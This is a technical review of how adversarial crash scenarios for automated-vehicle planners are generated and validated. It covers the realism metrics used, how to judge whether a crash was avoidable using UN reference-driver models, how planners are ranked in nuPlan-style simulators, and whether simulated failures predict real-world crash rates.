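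A generator can pass a test of realism because of how it builds its crashes. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) made 8,586 collisions by fitting a smooth curve from a logged vehicle's position to a chosen point of impact, and discarded any in which the vehicle left the road or hit someone else. The paths are smooth because of the formula for the curve, so their smoothness is not evidence of how people drive.

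Another common measure compares distributions. Cui and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the adversary's speeds or accelerations, $Q$, and those in the log, $P$:

$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\tfrac12(P_i+Q_i)$$

This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. SaFeR scores 0.161 for speed and Adv-BMT 0.251, so the speeds of SaFeR's adversaries are closer to those of the recorded drivers, but those drivers weren't crashing. Suppose drivers in the logs brake hard 2% of the time and drivers in real crashes 20% of the time. With just these two categories, the real crash drivers would score 0.07, while an adversary that braked hard only 2% of the time would score 0. The measure also doesn't account for when drivers brake, so braking two seconds before impact counts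 the same as braking two seconds after the danger has passed.

Off-road driving and collisions with bystanders are more useful as warnings of model error. Jing and colleagues combine nine such measures into a "reasonableness" score, on which CrashDojo does better than Safe-Sim. But real drivers also leave the road and hit bystanders, so the right rate in crashes isn't zero. An adversary can also stay in its lane and still drive unlike any human.

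The remaining check is human judgement, which in this field often means that the developers looked at some examples. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AuthSim* that lane changes at very short distances are contrived and rare in real traffic, and they count a longer average cut-in distance as a gain in authenticity. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021), however, calls very close cut-ins common. A count of real cut-ins by distance would be better evidence than either opinion. People watching boxes move on a map are also unlikely to notice that a driver braked half a second too early, although that difference can decide whether there is a crash.

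### Whether learned models interact as people do

Researchers who study driver behaviour use a different kind of test. They find a pattern in how people deal with one another on the road, then check whether a model reproduces it. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, did this with three motion predictors and recordings of two American motorways. For a car joining from a ramp, they defined its lead over a car already on the motorway as

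$$T=\frac{d_h}{v_h}-\frac{d_m}{v_m}$$

where $d_h$ and $v_h$ are the motorway car's distance to the merging point and its speed, and $d_m$ and $v_m$ are the same for the joining car. If the joining car is three seconds away and the other four, the lead is one second, and the joining car will usually go first.

All three predictors reproduced this pattern almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. This is weak evidence of human-like interaction, because one of the three predicts each vehicle without any information about the others. The vehicle that is closer in time tends to arrive first, so a model can reproduce the pattern without representing how drivers respond to each other.

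A better test is whether drivers already on the motorway move over to let someone in. On one of the two roads, drivers changed lanes significantly more often when they and the merging car would otherwise have arrived within a second of each other (p = 0.037). None of the predictors reproduced this difference. However, the evidence for the human pattern is weak. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five time windows on each road, and only one of the ten results was significant. Ten independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one significant result 40% of the time.

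Their clearer finding is that the predicted cars came within 0.3 metres of other vehicles more often than the recorded cars did. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and couldn't make room, so part of this is prediction error. The predictor with the smallest position error, 4.5 metres after five seconds, also captured the fewest lane changes in merging traffic, so low position error is a poor measure of how well a predictor reproduces behaviour. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) reports that a driver model from the literature, trained on each of 3,279 human lane changes and then put in the same conditions, crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases.

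These models are older than SMART, and newer ones may well do better. The tests also concern everyday driving. For crashes, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) offers the most relevant comparison. It compares a model of human collision avoidance with people who faced the same emergencies, some of whom crashed. The model reproduced which emergency caused more collisions, and its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, on data not used to fit it. However, about a tenth of the participants in the harder emergency collided without any noticeable reaction, possibly because they were distracted, and the model doesn't include distraction. Because the model is a hand-built theory of the driver, its success isn't evidence that learned traffic agents are realistic, but they could be tested in the same way.

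### One cut-in and three drivers

Judging whether a crash was avoidable requires deciding what a driver could have done. According to UN News (2026), new UN rules require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. An older rule, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, includes formulas that model such a driver.

Suppose the tested vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s when a van moves into its lane at a steady 12 m/s. The closing speed $\Delta v$ is 8 m/s. If the driver reacts after $t_r$ seconds, and the brakes take $t_b$ seconds to build up to a deceleration $a$, the car avoids contact by braking if the gap is at least about

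$$g=\Delta v\left(t_r+\frac{t_b}{2}\right)+\frac{\Delta v^2}{2a}$$

This is the condition that *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* gives for time to collision, multiplied by the closing speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) lists the reaction time and braking behind Regulation 157's basic requirement for the automated system. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the regulation's two human reference drivers. The competent and careful driver model brakes at a fixed strength, while the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes in proportion to the danger and would soon reach its maximum in this cut-in. Suppose each has reason to react when the gap is 14 metres.

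| Driver | Reaction (s) | Brake build-up (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Gap needed (m) | Result at 14 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement for the automated system | 0.35 | none | 6 | 8.1 | no contact |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 | 0.47 | 6 | 13.2 | no contact |
| Competent and careful driver model | 1.15 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 15.8 | contact at about 5 m/s |

The same regulation therefore contains two models of a human driver, and only one of them avoids this crash. Real drivers vary too. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) assumes reaction times with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28. With the Fuzzy Safety Model's brakes, a driver has to react within 0.85 seconds to avoid the crash, and about 45% would. If the brakes worked instantly, 76% would. It makes more sense to give the share of drivers who would avoid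 a crash than to label it avoidable or unavoidable.

If the gap is shortened to 12 metres, neither human reference driver can stop in time. But suppose moving one metre sideways would clear the van, and there is room to do so. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then swerves at 4 m/s² needs another 0.71 seconds to move that far. The car closes 11.7 metres in those 1.46 seconds, so it just gets past. A test that includes only braking would classify this crash as unavoidable.

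### How good the reference drivers are

Olleja and colleagues tested both human reference driver models on 38 real near-miss cut-ins from SHRP-2. They removed the real driver's braking, held the car's speed constant, and let each model take over. The competent and careful driver model crashed in three encounters where ordinary volunteers had avoided a crash. The Fuzzy Safety Model generally braked much earlier than the volunteers. The three crashes are strong evidence that the competent and careful driver model is sometimes too weak a standard. We can't estimate from this sample how many attentive people would have crashed, because it includes only drivers who avoided a crash by braking instead of steering.

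The choice of reference driver will probably matter more under the newer UN rules. According to the record of a March 2026 UN meeting, published by GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer would then have to justify its own idea of a competent driver.

CARS checks whether a reference driver could have avoided each generated crash. After the tested vehicle crashes, Xiao and colleagues rerun the scene with the adversary's path unchanged and a reference driver braking along the tested vehicle's path. A crash counts against the planner only if the reference driver avoids it. Of 408 crashes, the reference driver avoided 88.7% when it followed the Fuzzy Safety Model, 79.7% when it followed a Japanese version of the competent and careful driver model, and 97.1% when it followed Responsibility-Sensitive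 Safety, a set of safe-distance formulas. It avoided 73.8% of the crashes under all three models and failed to avoid 2.2% under any of them.

The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 7.3% of STRIVE's crashes and 44.8% of Safe-Sim's. The Safe-Sim figure appears to be based on only 29 crashes, since 13 were avoidable. The STRIVE figure is harder to reconcile with Rempe and colleagues' own test, which found a way to avoid more than 80% of STRIVE's crashes. The two tests used different planners and scenes, and they also defined "avoidable" differently. Rempe and colleagues' search allows steering and uses the whole future, whereas the Fuzzy Safety Model can only brake, after a delay, for danger that has already appeared. Most of STRIVE's crashes may be avoidable in principle, but not by an ordinary driver.

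The percentages also depend on how badly the planner drives. Gentle braking would have prevented 35.6% of the avoidable CARS crashes, so the planner under test had obvious faults. A perfect planner would have only unavoidable crashes, so the avoidable share would be zero however good the generator was. Developers should therefore compare generators on the same planner and not treat 88.7% as a fixed property of CARS.

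### Keeping an escape open

Some methods try to prevent unavoidable crashes while the adversary is still moving. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, use the kind of network that SaFeR later adopted to estimate whether the tested vehicle still has an escape. They call the situations with an escape the largest feasible region. FREA's adversary learns by reinforcement, and the region determines what it learns from each action:

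$$A=A_{\text{attack}}\,I+A_{\text{escape}}\,(1-I)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the tested vehicle is inside the region both before and after the action, and 0 otherwise. The adversary learns to head for a point of conflict while the tested vehicle can still escape, and to give that vehicle room again once it no longer can.

At simulated junctions, this cut the collision rate from 37.5% to 5.0%, so FREA mostly produces near misses. But the tested vehicle was outside the estimated region far more often than it crashed, with an "infeasible ratio" of 31.1%. Some of that gap is expected, because the network counts coming too close as a failure and the adversary backs off, but the rest may be error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated region changes with the training settings because their data was limited, and that the adversary tends to break traffic rules.

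The training method itself can miss escapes. A network can't try every possible way of driving, so it learns from examples, each with a value $Q_i$ that is low if the tested vehicle stayed clear and high if it didn't. It then fits a value $V$ for the situation by minimising

$$\sum_i\left|\tau-\mathbb 1[Q_i>V]\right|(Q_i-V)^2$$

With $\tau=0.8$, SaFeR's setting, examples safer than $V$ count four times as much as more dangerous ones, which pulls $V$ towards the best driving in the data. SaFeR scores a safe moment as −1 and a violation as 16. Suppose half of the examples from some situation escaped and half didn't. In this simplified case,

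$$V=0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times16=2.4$$

The value is positive, indicating no escape, even though half of the examples escaped. It drops to zero only when 80% of them do. Cui and colleagues chose their settings so that the average over all situations was close to zero, but this doesn't correct the values for individual situations. When the value wrongly rules out an escape, SaFeR discards a useful test. In situations unlike its training data, the network can also make the opposite error and indicate an escape where none exists.

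A planner can show that a crash was avoidable by avoiding it, but if it fails, a better planner might still have succeeded. Cui and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't support their conclusion that most of Adv-BMT's crashes are theoretically unavoidable. It used a learned planner, which avoided a crash in only 32.4% of Adv-BMT's encounters, a far smaller share than in SaFeR's. That planner also supplied some of the data used to train SaFeR's network, so it isn't an independent test. Xiao and colleagues are more careful, noting that a reference driver who can only brake gives a lower bound on how many crashes are avoidable. At German roundabouts, where steering matters more, the Fuzzy Safety Model's figure for avoidable crashes fell to 57.5%.

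Automated driving systems can also avoid crashes that no human reference driver could. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in 108 cut-ins, many of which began with a time to collision between 0.32 and 2.17 seconds. It avoided contact in all of them and usually braked at once. In the tightest of these, a driver who needs 0.75 seconds to react could not have avoided a collision if the van cutting in had held its speed.

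To prove that a crash is unavoidable, a developer has to rule out everything the car could do to avoid it. In the cut-in, a car that can brake at no more than 6 m/s² needs a gap of 5.3 metres, even if it brakes without delay. With a smaller gap and no room to steer, that car is certain to crash, but a car that can brake at 7.6 m/s² needs only 4.2 metres.

Building the escape into the adversary's behaviour also makes that behaviour less realistic. SaFeR's adversary leaves the other car a way out every half second, which a van driver looking at a phone wouldn't do. Generating crashes first and then discarding those nobody could have avoided doesn't change the van's motion, so it is the better choice when realism matters.

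### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers also need to test the realism measures on real crashes. They could score reconstructed crashes, such as those in GIDAS, in the same way as generated ones. If real crashes exceed a limit on jerk or get a poor score for their speeds, the measure is wrong for judging generated crashes. This test would take less work than building another generator.

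The most convincing test of crash generators would start from the traffic five seconds before real crashes, with crashes and locations that the developers had not used. Each generator would produce many crashes from each starting point, and researchers would compare them with the real ones on when and how hard drivers braked, how many never reacted, and how fast the vehicles were going at impact. Matching the mix of crash types wouldn't be enough. If a model trained only on ordinary driving matched the final seconds as well as one trained with crash data, the case for collecting that data would be much weaker.

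Researchers need human drivers to test whether generated crashes are avoidable. They could put a hundred people in a driving simulator, in the tested vehicle's seat, and have each face the same generated cut-in without knowing when it would come. If 45 of them avoided a crash, the standard error would be about five percentage points, precise enough to show which of the UN's reference drivers better matches human performance. If nobody avoided a crash, researchers would still need to search for a maneuver that would, using steering as well as braking. If the search found none, they would need to calculate whether avoiding the crash was within the car's physical limits.

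## Whether failures in simulation show how safe a vehicle is

Engineers could use a set of realistic, avoidable crashes to list faults to repair, but not to measure how safe the vehicle is. To measure safety, they would need a planner's simulation results to depend mainly on the planner rather than the traffic model, and to match what happens on real roads. Researchers have begun to test the first condition, but there is hardly any public evidence on the second.

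### One planner in two kinds of traffic

When Hagedorn and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM agents with SMART, scores fell more for some types of planner than for others. They tested 13 planners and a replay of the recorded human drive, making 14 entries. Scores run from 0 to 100, and Val14 is a general set of 1,090 scenes.

| Type of planner | Number | Average change on Val14 | Average change on Test14-hard |
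|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Learned, with added rules | 4 | −3.25 | −4.75 |
| Learned by imitation | 6 | −5.17 | −2.83 |
| Learned by reinforcement | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that rules keep a planner steady in easy traffic but can't express the negotiation that hard scenes require. The groups of planners are too small to support much of this. One of the two rule-based planners lost nothing on Val14 and 7 points on the hard set, while the other lost 4 points on Val14 and 2 on the hard set.

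They also write that IDM agents distort the ranking of planners, but their table shows very little distortion. On Val14, only one pair of planners clearly changes order, and those two were a point apart to begin with. On the hard set, two pairs of adjacent planners swap places. In either kind of traffic, a developer who only wanted to pick the best of these planners would have chosen CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning, or one of its close rivals.

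Scores changed more in particular situations than they did overall. The IDM planner, which drives the tested vehicle by the same car-following rule, scored 77 on Val14 with both kinds of traffic. But with SMART, its score was about 16 points lower in scenes with several vehicles nearby and about 8 points higher when starting a left turn. An engineer testing left turns would therefore reach different conclusions depending on the simulator. Flaws in SMART may also have caused some of the losses, since ReactSim-Bench found that SMART's agents often react badly when the tested vehicle leaves the recorded path.

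### Lane changes in dense traffic

The sharpest differences came from 30 scenes in which the tested vehicle has to change lanes, ten each in light, medium and dense traffic. These are some of the scores:

| Planner | Type | Light traffic, IDM | Light traffic, SMART | Dense traffic, IDM | Dense traffic, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rule-based | 63 | 59 | 63 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 61 | 62 | 62 | 46 |
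| DTPP | learned, with rules | 65 | 58 | 73 | 24 |
| GC-PGP | imitation | 27 | 35 | 61 | 0 |
| PlanCNN | imitation | 46 | 56 | 61 | 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 40 | 21 | 16 | 27 |
| CaRL | reinforcement | 63 | 69 | 66 | 29 |

The scores of GC-PGP and PlanCNN fall from 61 to zero when only the traffic model changes. CaRL, the best planner overall, loses more than half its score. It was trained among IDM agents, and Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that this made it rely on those agents being passive. They describe learned planners as declining suddenly at a tipping point and rule-based planners as declining more gradually.

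Diffusion Planner is an exception to this pattern, because it has no rules to fall back on but does better in dense traffic with SMART than with IDM. With ten scenes per density, one scene can change a score by ten points, and some of the IDM results look like noise. For example, GC-PGP scores 27 in light traffic and 61 in dense traffic, where changing lanes should be harder.

The dense scenes are also an odd test of skill because, as Hagedorn and colleagues acknowledge, a lane change there is often infeasible. Rule-based planners fail more gracefully because they tend to stay in their lane. That is sensible when there is no gap, but a planner that never changes lanes would do the same. The test does show that some learned planners attempt a lane change when they shouldn't, or fail in some other way. It is unknown how often they would meet such traffic on a real road.

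These scenes also lacked the dangerous behaviour that a stress test needs, because SMART always took its most probable token. The score therefore measures how well a planner handles one typical continuation of each scene. Some of the evidence that SMART is realistic comes from Waymo's contest, where each model produces 32 varied rollouts, so that evidence doesn't apply directly to this deterministic version. Hagedorn and colleagues' software can also draw movements at random, and they propose this as a next step.

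### Two studies that disagree about the same planners

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran much the same experiment in *nuPlan-R* with a different traffic model, a diffusion model based on Nexus, and got nearly the opposite result. In ordinary scenes, a replay of the recorded human driver scored 75.86 with IDM agents and 94.25 with the learned ones. In Hagedorn and colleagues' test on Val14, the human replay's score fell from 80 to 76 with the switch to learned agents.

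Both groups used the Test14-hard scenes, so their results can be set side by side:

| Driver of the tested vehicle | IDM agents (Hagedorn) | SMART agents (Hagedorn) | IDM agents (Peng) | Diffusion agents (Peng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replay | 69 | 64 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
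| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60.3 | 73.4 |

With IDM agents, the two groups' scores differ by about a point at most, so their planners and scoring must be nearly the same. With learned agents, the groups disagree about which planner is better. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points with SMART agents and loses to it by 8 with diffusion agents.

The likeliest explanation is that most traffic in nuPlan-R still follows the log. To save computation, and to keep errors from building up, Peng and colleagues let only a few vehicles react. They choose those with the highest values of

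$$I_i=w_d\,e^{-d_i/d_0}+w_v\frac{|v_i|}{\max_j|v_j|}+w_h\left(1-|\cos\Delta\theta_i|\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to the tested vehicle, $d_0$ a reference distance, $v_i$ the relative velocity and $\Delta\theta_i$ the difference in heading. The $w$'s are weights. A close, fast vehicle crossing at a right angle scores highest. An oncoming van gets nothing from the heading term, because the cosine of 180 degrees is −1, though its relative speed will usually be high. Every vehicle that isn't selected replays its recorded movement.

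A replayed human driver fits into traffic like this because most of the other vehicles are where they were when the human was driving. SMART moves the simulated vehicles independently of the log, so they may reach a junction earlier or later than they really did, and the replayed human can't respond. The human score therefore mainly measures how far the traffic departs from the log. A perfect traffic model would often depart from it, since real drivers could have done many other things, and a replayed driver would score poorly in some of those cases. So 94.25 doesn't show that the diffusion agents are more realistic than SMART.

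Planners trained by imitation probably benefit in the same way, because they tend to stay close to what the human did. Their scores in pure log replay support this. On Val14, Hagedorn and colleagues list log-replay scores of 94 for the human, 90 for Diffusion Planner, 85 for PlanTF and 59 for GC-PGP. In nuPlan-R's ordinary scenes, the same four score 94.3, 88.5, 85.0 and 59.8. Some of this agreement is luck, because the two sets of scenes differ, but it suggests that nuPlan-R's traffic behaves more like a recording than the word "reactive" implies.

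Peng and colleagues do have independent evidence for their agents, which produced a distribution of times to collision much closer to the logs than IDM agents did. Fewer vehicles also collided with the tested vehicle (1.45% against 2.33%). But replaying part of the log also makes traffic resemble the log, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the replay.

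Results from a third traffic model agree with those of Hagedorn and colleagues on PDM-Closed. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added people and vehicles to nuPlan scenes and used a language model to carry out written instructions for them. The situations include people boarding vehicles or fetching objects from the road. On a scale from 0 to 1, PDM-Hybrid scored 0.651, PDM-Closed 0.644 and Diffusion Planner 0.373, slightly below the simple IDM planner's 0.409. To save time, Gu and colleagues generated the people's movements in advance and replayed them for every planner, so pedestrians could not react to the car. The traffic in all three benchmarks is described as interactive, but the term has a different meaning in each.

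### Training on generated danger

Another way to judge simulated failures is to train a planner on them. If the planner then avoids collisions in a simulator it wasn't trained in, the failures must have included some driving problems that aren't specific to the program that produced them.

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, tried this with end-to-end planners, which turn camera images directly into a path. These planners need pictures as well as positions, so the method starts by building an editable 3D model of a recorded nuScenes scene. It then

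1. picks a point on the recording car's path 5 to 15 seconds ahead
2. plans a drivable route for another vehicle that reaches this point at the same moment
3. plans a swerve or a stop that would avoid the collision
4. renders the camera images and discards faulty scenes

A conventional route-finding program generates the threatening vehicle's path, so the vehicle follows a feasible path but doesn't necessarily drive as a person would. The path that avoids this vehicle serves as the correct answer in training. The researchers made 188 usable scenes from 53 recorded ones and trained on 100 of them, mixed with ordinary driving.

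They tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a separate simulator that puts the tested vehicle on a collision course with a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle. The collision rate of one planner, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. Another planner, UniAD, improved only from 66.7% to 65.2%, and it collided slightly more often with oncoming and crossing vehicles.

Open-loop tests can be a poor guide to how well a planner drives. In 20 unseen scenes from the new method, UniAD's average distance from the correct path three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0, but this brought almost no benefit once the planner had to drive. SparseDrive moved slightly further from the correct path, from 2.0 to 2.4 metres, yet its collision rate in NeuroNCAP nearly halved. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive gained more because they had added typical evasive paths to the list it can choose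 from. Adding these paths without training raised its collision rate to 57.0%, so the longer list did not help on its own.

The improvement is probably smaller than the headline figure. SparseDrive drove best in closed loop after two rounds of training and then got worse, so Theocharous and colleagues report the version from the second round. They probably chose it by its NeuroNCAP results, which would tend to inflate the improvement. They also didn't train a version for the same time on ordinary scenes alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the dangerous scenes. The training also made SparseDrive follow the human path less closely on ordinary nuScenes driving, where its distance from that path after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

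### Scenes aimed at one planner

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparisons that *CriticalScenes* lacks. It first examines why end-to-end planners crash in NeuroNCAP. One planner, DiffusionDrive, had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so the fault lay in its decisions rather than its detection.

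To find situations that a particular planner handles badly, they search for an adversary whose movements lead it into a collision. Rendering camera images at every step of such a search would take far too long. They therefore copy the part of the planner that makes decisions, $f$, freeze it, and train a small network $A_\theta$ to supply its usual inputs from a plain description of the scene, $b$:

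$$\hat\pi(b)=f(A_\theta(b))$$

The copy $\hat\pi$ needs no images, and the search can take derivatives through it. Unlike STRIVE's stand-in, which only imitates a planner's path, it contains the planner's own decision network. Even so, on ordinary nuScenes scenes, it predicted only 54% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, and about a third of the collisions it predicted didn't happen with the real planner.

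The search keeps the closest approach for each combination of timing and angle, which prevents it from finding the same crash again and again. A second search looks for an escape that clears the adversary by four metres after a one-second delay. About 15% of the attacks had no such escape and were dropped. Seyam and colleagues rendered 50 scenes for each planner and trained on them along with ordinary driving. They trained other copies on four alternatives of the same size:

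| Added training scenes | SparseDrive's collision rate | DiffusionDrive's collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Returning to the path after a displacement | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Close passes aimed at no planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

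These results are averages over three training runs, and they are the best available evidence that what a planner learns from generated dangerous scenarios can carry over to another simulator. The planner's performance in ordinary driving barely declined.

Seyam and colleagues conclude that dangerous training scenes are specific to a planner. This holds well for DiffusionDrive, which improved by 18.3 points when trained on attacks designed for it but by only 6.7 points when trained on attacks designed for SparseDrive. SparseDrive gained 15.8 points from its own attacks and still gained 12.3 from those designed for DiffusionDrive, so most of its improvement did not depend on which planner the attacks were designed for. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mainly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included vehicles that approached head-on or braked in front.

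A fixed set of scenes that exposes one planner's faults may miss another's, so two planners with the same collision rate on that set may not be equally safe. If testers instead design scenes to make each planner crash, the planners face different scenes and their collision rates are not comparable.

### The same planner with two collision rates

Before any extra training, SparseDrive's collision rate was 52.7% in *CriticalScenes* and 28.0% in Seyam and colleagues' study, although both used the same benchmark. The rate after training in one study was close to the rate before training in the other. Both studies average the three types of encounter equally, so the averaging doesn't explain the gap. Differences in software settings or in the released version of the planner might, but neither paper discusses the discrepancy. Comparisons within each study are still useful because the settings stay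 the same, but the absolute rates don't measure safety, since they can nearly double between laboratories.

Even within one study, the collision rate depends on the mix of scenes. DiffusionDrive hit about 7% of stationary vehicles, 57% of oncoming ones and 50% of crossing ones. The benchmark weights the three types equally, which gives an average of 37.5%. Weighting every run equally gives 29.0%, because more of the runs involve stationary vehicles. If 90% of encounters involved stationary vehicles and 5% each of the other types, the rate would be about 11%. None of these mixes comes from real traffic data.

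### The Michigan near-miss study

A University of Michigan study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, seems to offer evidence from a real car. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* reports that researchers trained driving software on near misses as well as crashes, and that the vehicle's safety performance improved by 90% in tests at the Mcity track.

Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, describes a "seesaw problem" in which engineers train the software to fix one fault, and later another side of the same fault or a new one appears. Unlike a crash, a near miss includes a manoeuvre that worked as well as what went wrong. Near misses are also about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, so they provide far more examples. The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars* adds that the method generates these situations in simulation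 and prioritises the most valuable ones. The study probably matches code that the same laboratory released two years earlier as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024).

The 90% is much harder to interpret because neither announcement states what improved or which software served as the baseline. A picture caption in the first one also changes the figure to "up to 90%". The number could refer to crashes per mile, failed tests or a score that combines several measures. The baseline could be the same software before any training on dangerous situations, or software trained on crashes alone. Only the second baseline would isolate the value of near misses.

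The starting crash rate matters as much. In the Mcity simulation described earlier, Autoware.Universe crashed about a thousand times as often as an average human driver. If it had 90% fewer crashes, it would still crash about a hundred times as often. A vehicle that already matched human drivers would, with the same reduction, crash a tenth as often as they do.

The advantage of a track test over the NeuroNCAP results is that real brakes and steering carry out the planner's decisions. But in the same group's 2023 track tests, the real car drove among simulated vehicles. If the new tests did the same, their results still depend on how realistic the simulated drivers were.

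### From failed tests to a crash rate

A single failure is much easier to confirm than a failure rate. If a simulated van cuts in and the planner doesn't brake, engineers can repeat the cut-in on a track with a soft target and see whether the real car brakes. They can do this without knowing how often such cut-ins happen.

Even then, engineers have to decide which failures are the planner's. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies a failure search to a commercial autonomous truck. The 300 generated runs included nine collisions and ten near misses. The researchers counted a collision as unavoidable if avoiding it would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the truck's limit. By this criterion, four collisions were unavoidable and five were planner failures. The classification depends heavily on when the required braking is calculated.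 If the truck waits too long to brake, the gap can shrink so much that a collision it could have avoided is counted as unavoidable.

Because the search was designed to find failures, five failures in 300 runs don't mean the vehicle fails 1.7% of the time. Importance sampling can correct for this if the traffic model's probabilities are right. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes a shortcut that runs 118 selected 15-second cases, records whether the vehicle passes or fails each one, and weights the cases to estimate accidents per unit of distance.

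The estimated crash rate depends almost entirely on the weights. At an average speed of 10 m/s, the 118 cases cover 17.7 kilometres, or about 11 miles, so without weights one failure would mean roughly 90,000 crashes per million miles. If the failed case represents a situation that a car meets once in 100,000 miles, the failure adds ten crashes per million miles, several times the human rate, but it adds only 0.1 if the car meets the situation once in ten million miles. The test can't show which frequency is correct. Someone has to measure how often the situation occurs on real roads, and the recordings lack that information for the rarest situations.

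### Comparisons with the road

A developer could provide direct evidence by publishing the crash rate that its simulator predicts for certain streets before releasing a version of its software, and later comparing that prediction with the actual crash rate there. No developer appears to have published such a comparison. Developers may well make these comparisons internally, but outsiders can't check them.

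Waymo's driverless cars have driven far enough to test a simulator's forecast of injury crashes. Suppose a simulator had predicted twice the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles that the cars really had. Over 15 million miles, the forecast would be 20 injury crashes, and the cars would have had about ten. If the forecast were right, the chance of ten or fewer would be only about 1%, so a twofold error would show up in less than a sixteenth of the distance that the cars had driven by June 2026. The test is harder because developers keep changing the software, so each forecast would have to specify a version and be checked against only that version's miles.

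Waymo's published road record shows how often its cars crash, which is strong evidence about their safety. But it doesn't show that a simulator would have predicted that record, since the good results could equally come from careful track testing, remote staff or cautious choices about where to drive.

The closest published match between simulated and real crash rates involves only human drivers. Yan and colleagues reproduced the rate at one Ann Arbor roundabout almost exactly, but they had adjusted the model to match it.

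EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they can show that the simulation is credible. The credibility assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how well trained its users are, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. UN guidelines on validating automated driving contain much the same scheme.

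These rules let manufacturers determine the required accuracy in their own analysis, and manufacturers must submit the evidence to the approval authority but don't have to publish it. They can meet much of the requirement by staging the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and comparing the car's braking and position. This is a good check of the car's physics and of how its software responds to a particular cut-in. Because engineers decide what the other drivers do on a track, the comparison can't check how often real drivers cut in, how late they brake or how they react to a car that hesitates in the middle of a turn.

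The monitoring that the draft UN rules emphasise would provide road results to compare with the simulator's predictions. Regulators could require manufacturers to submit those predictions before the vehicles go into service.
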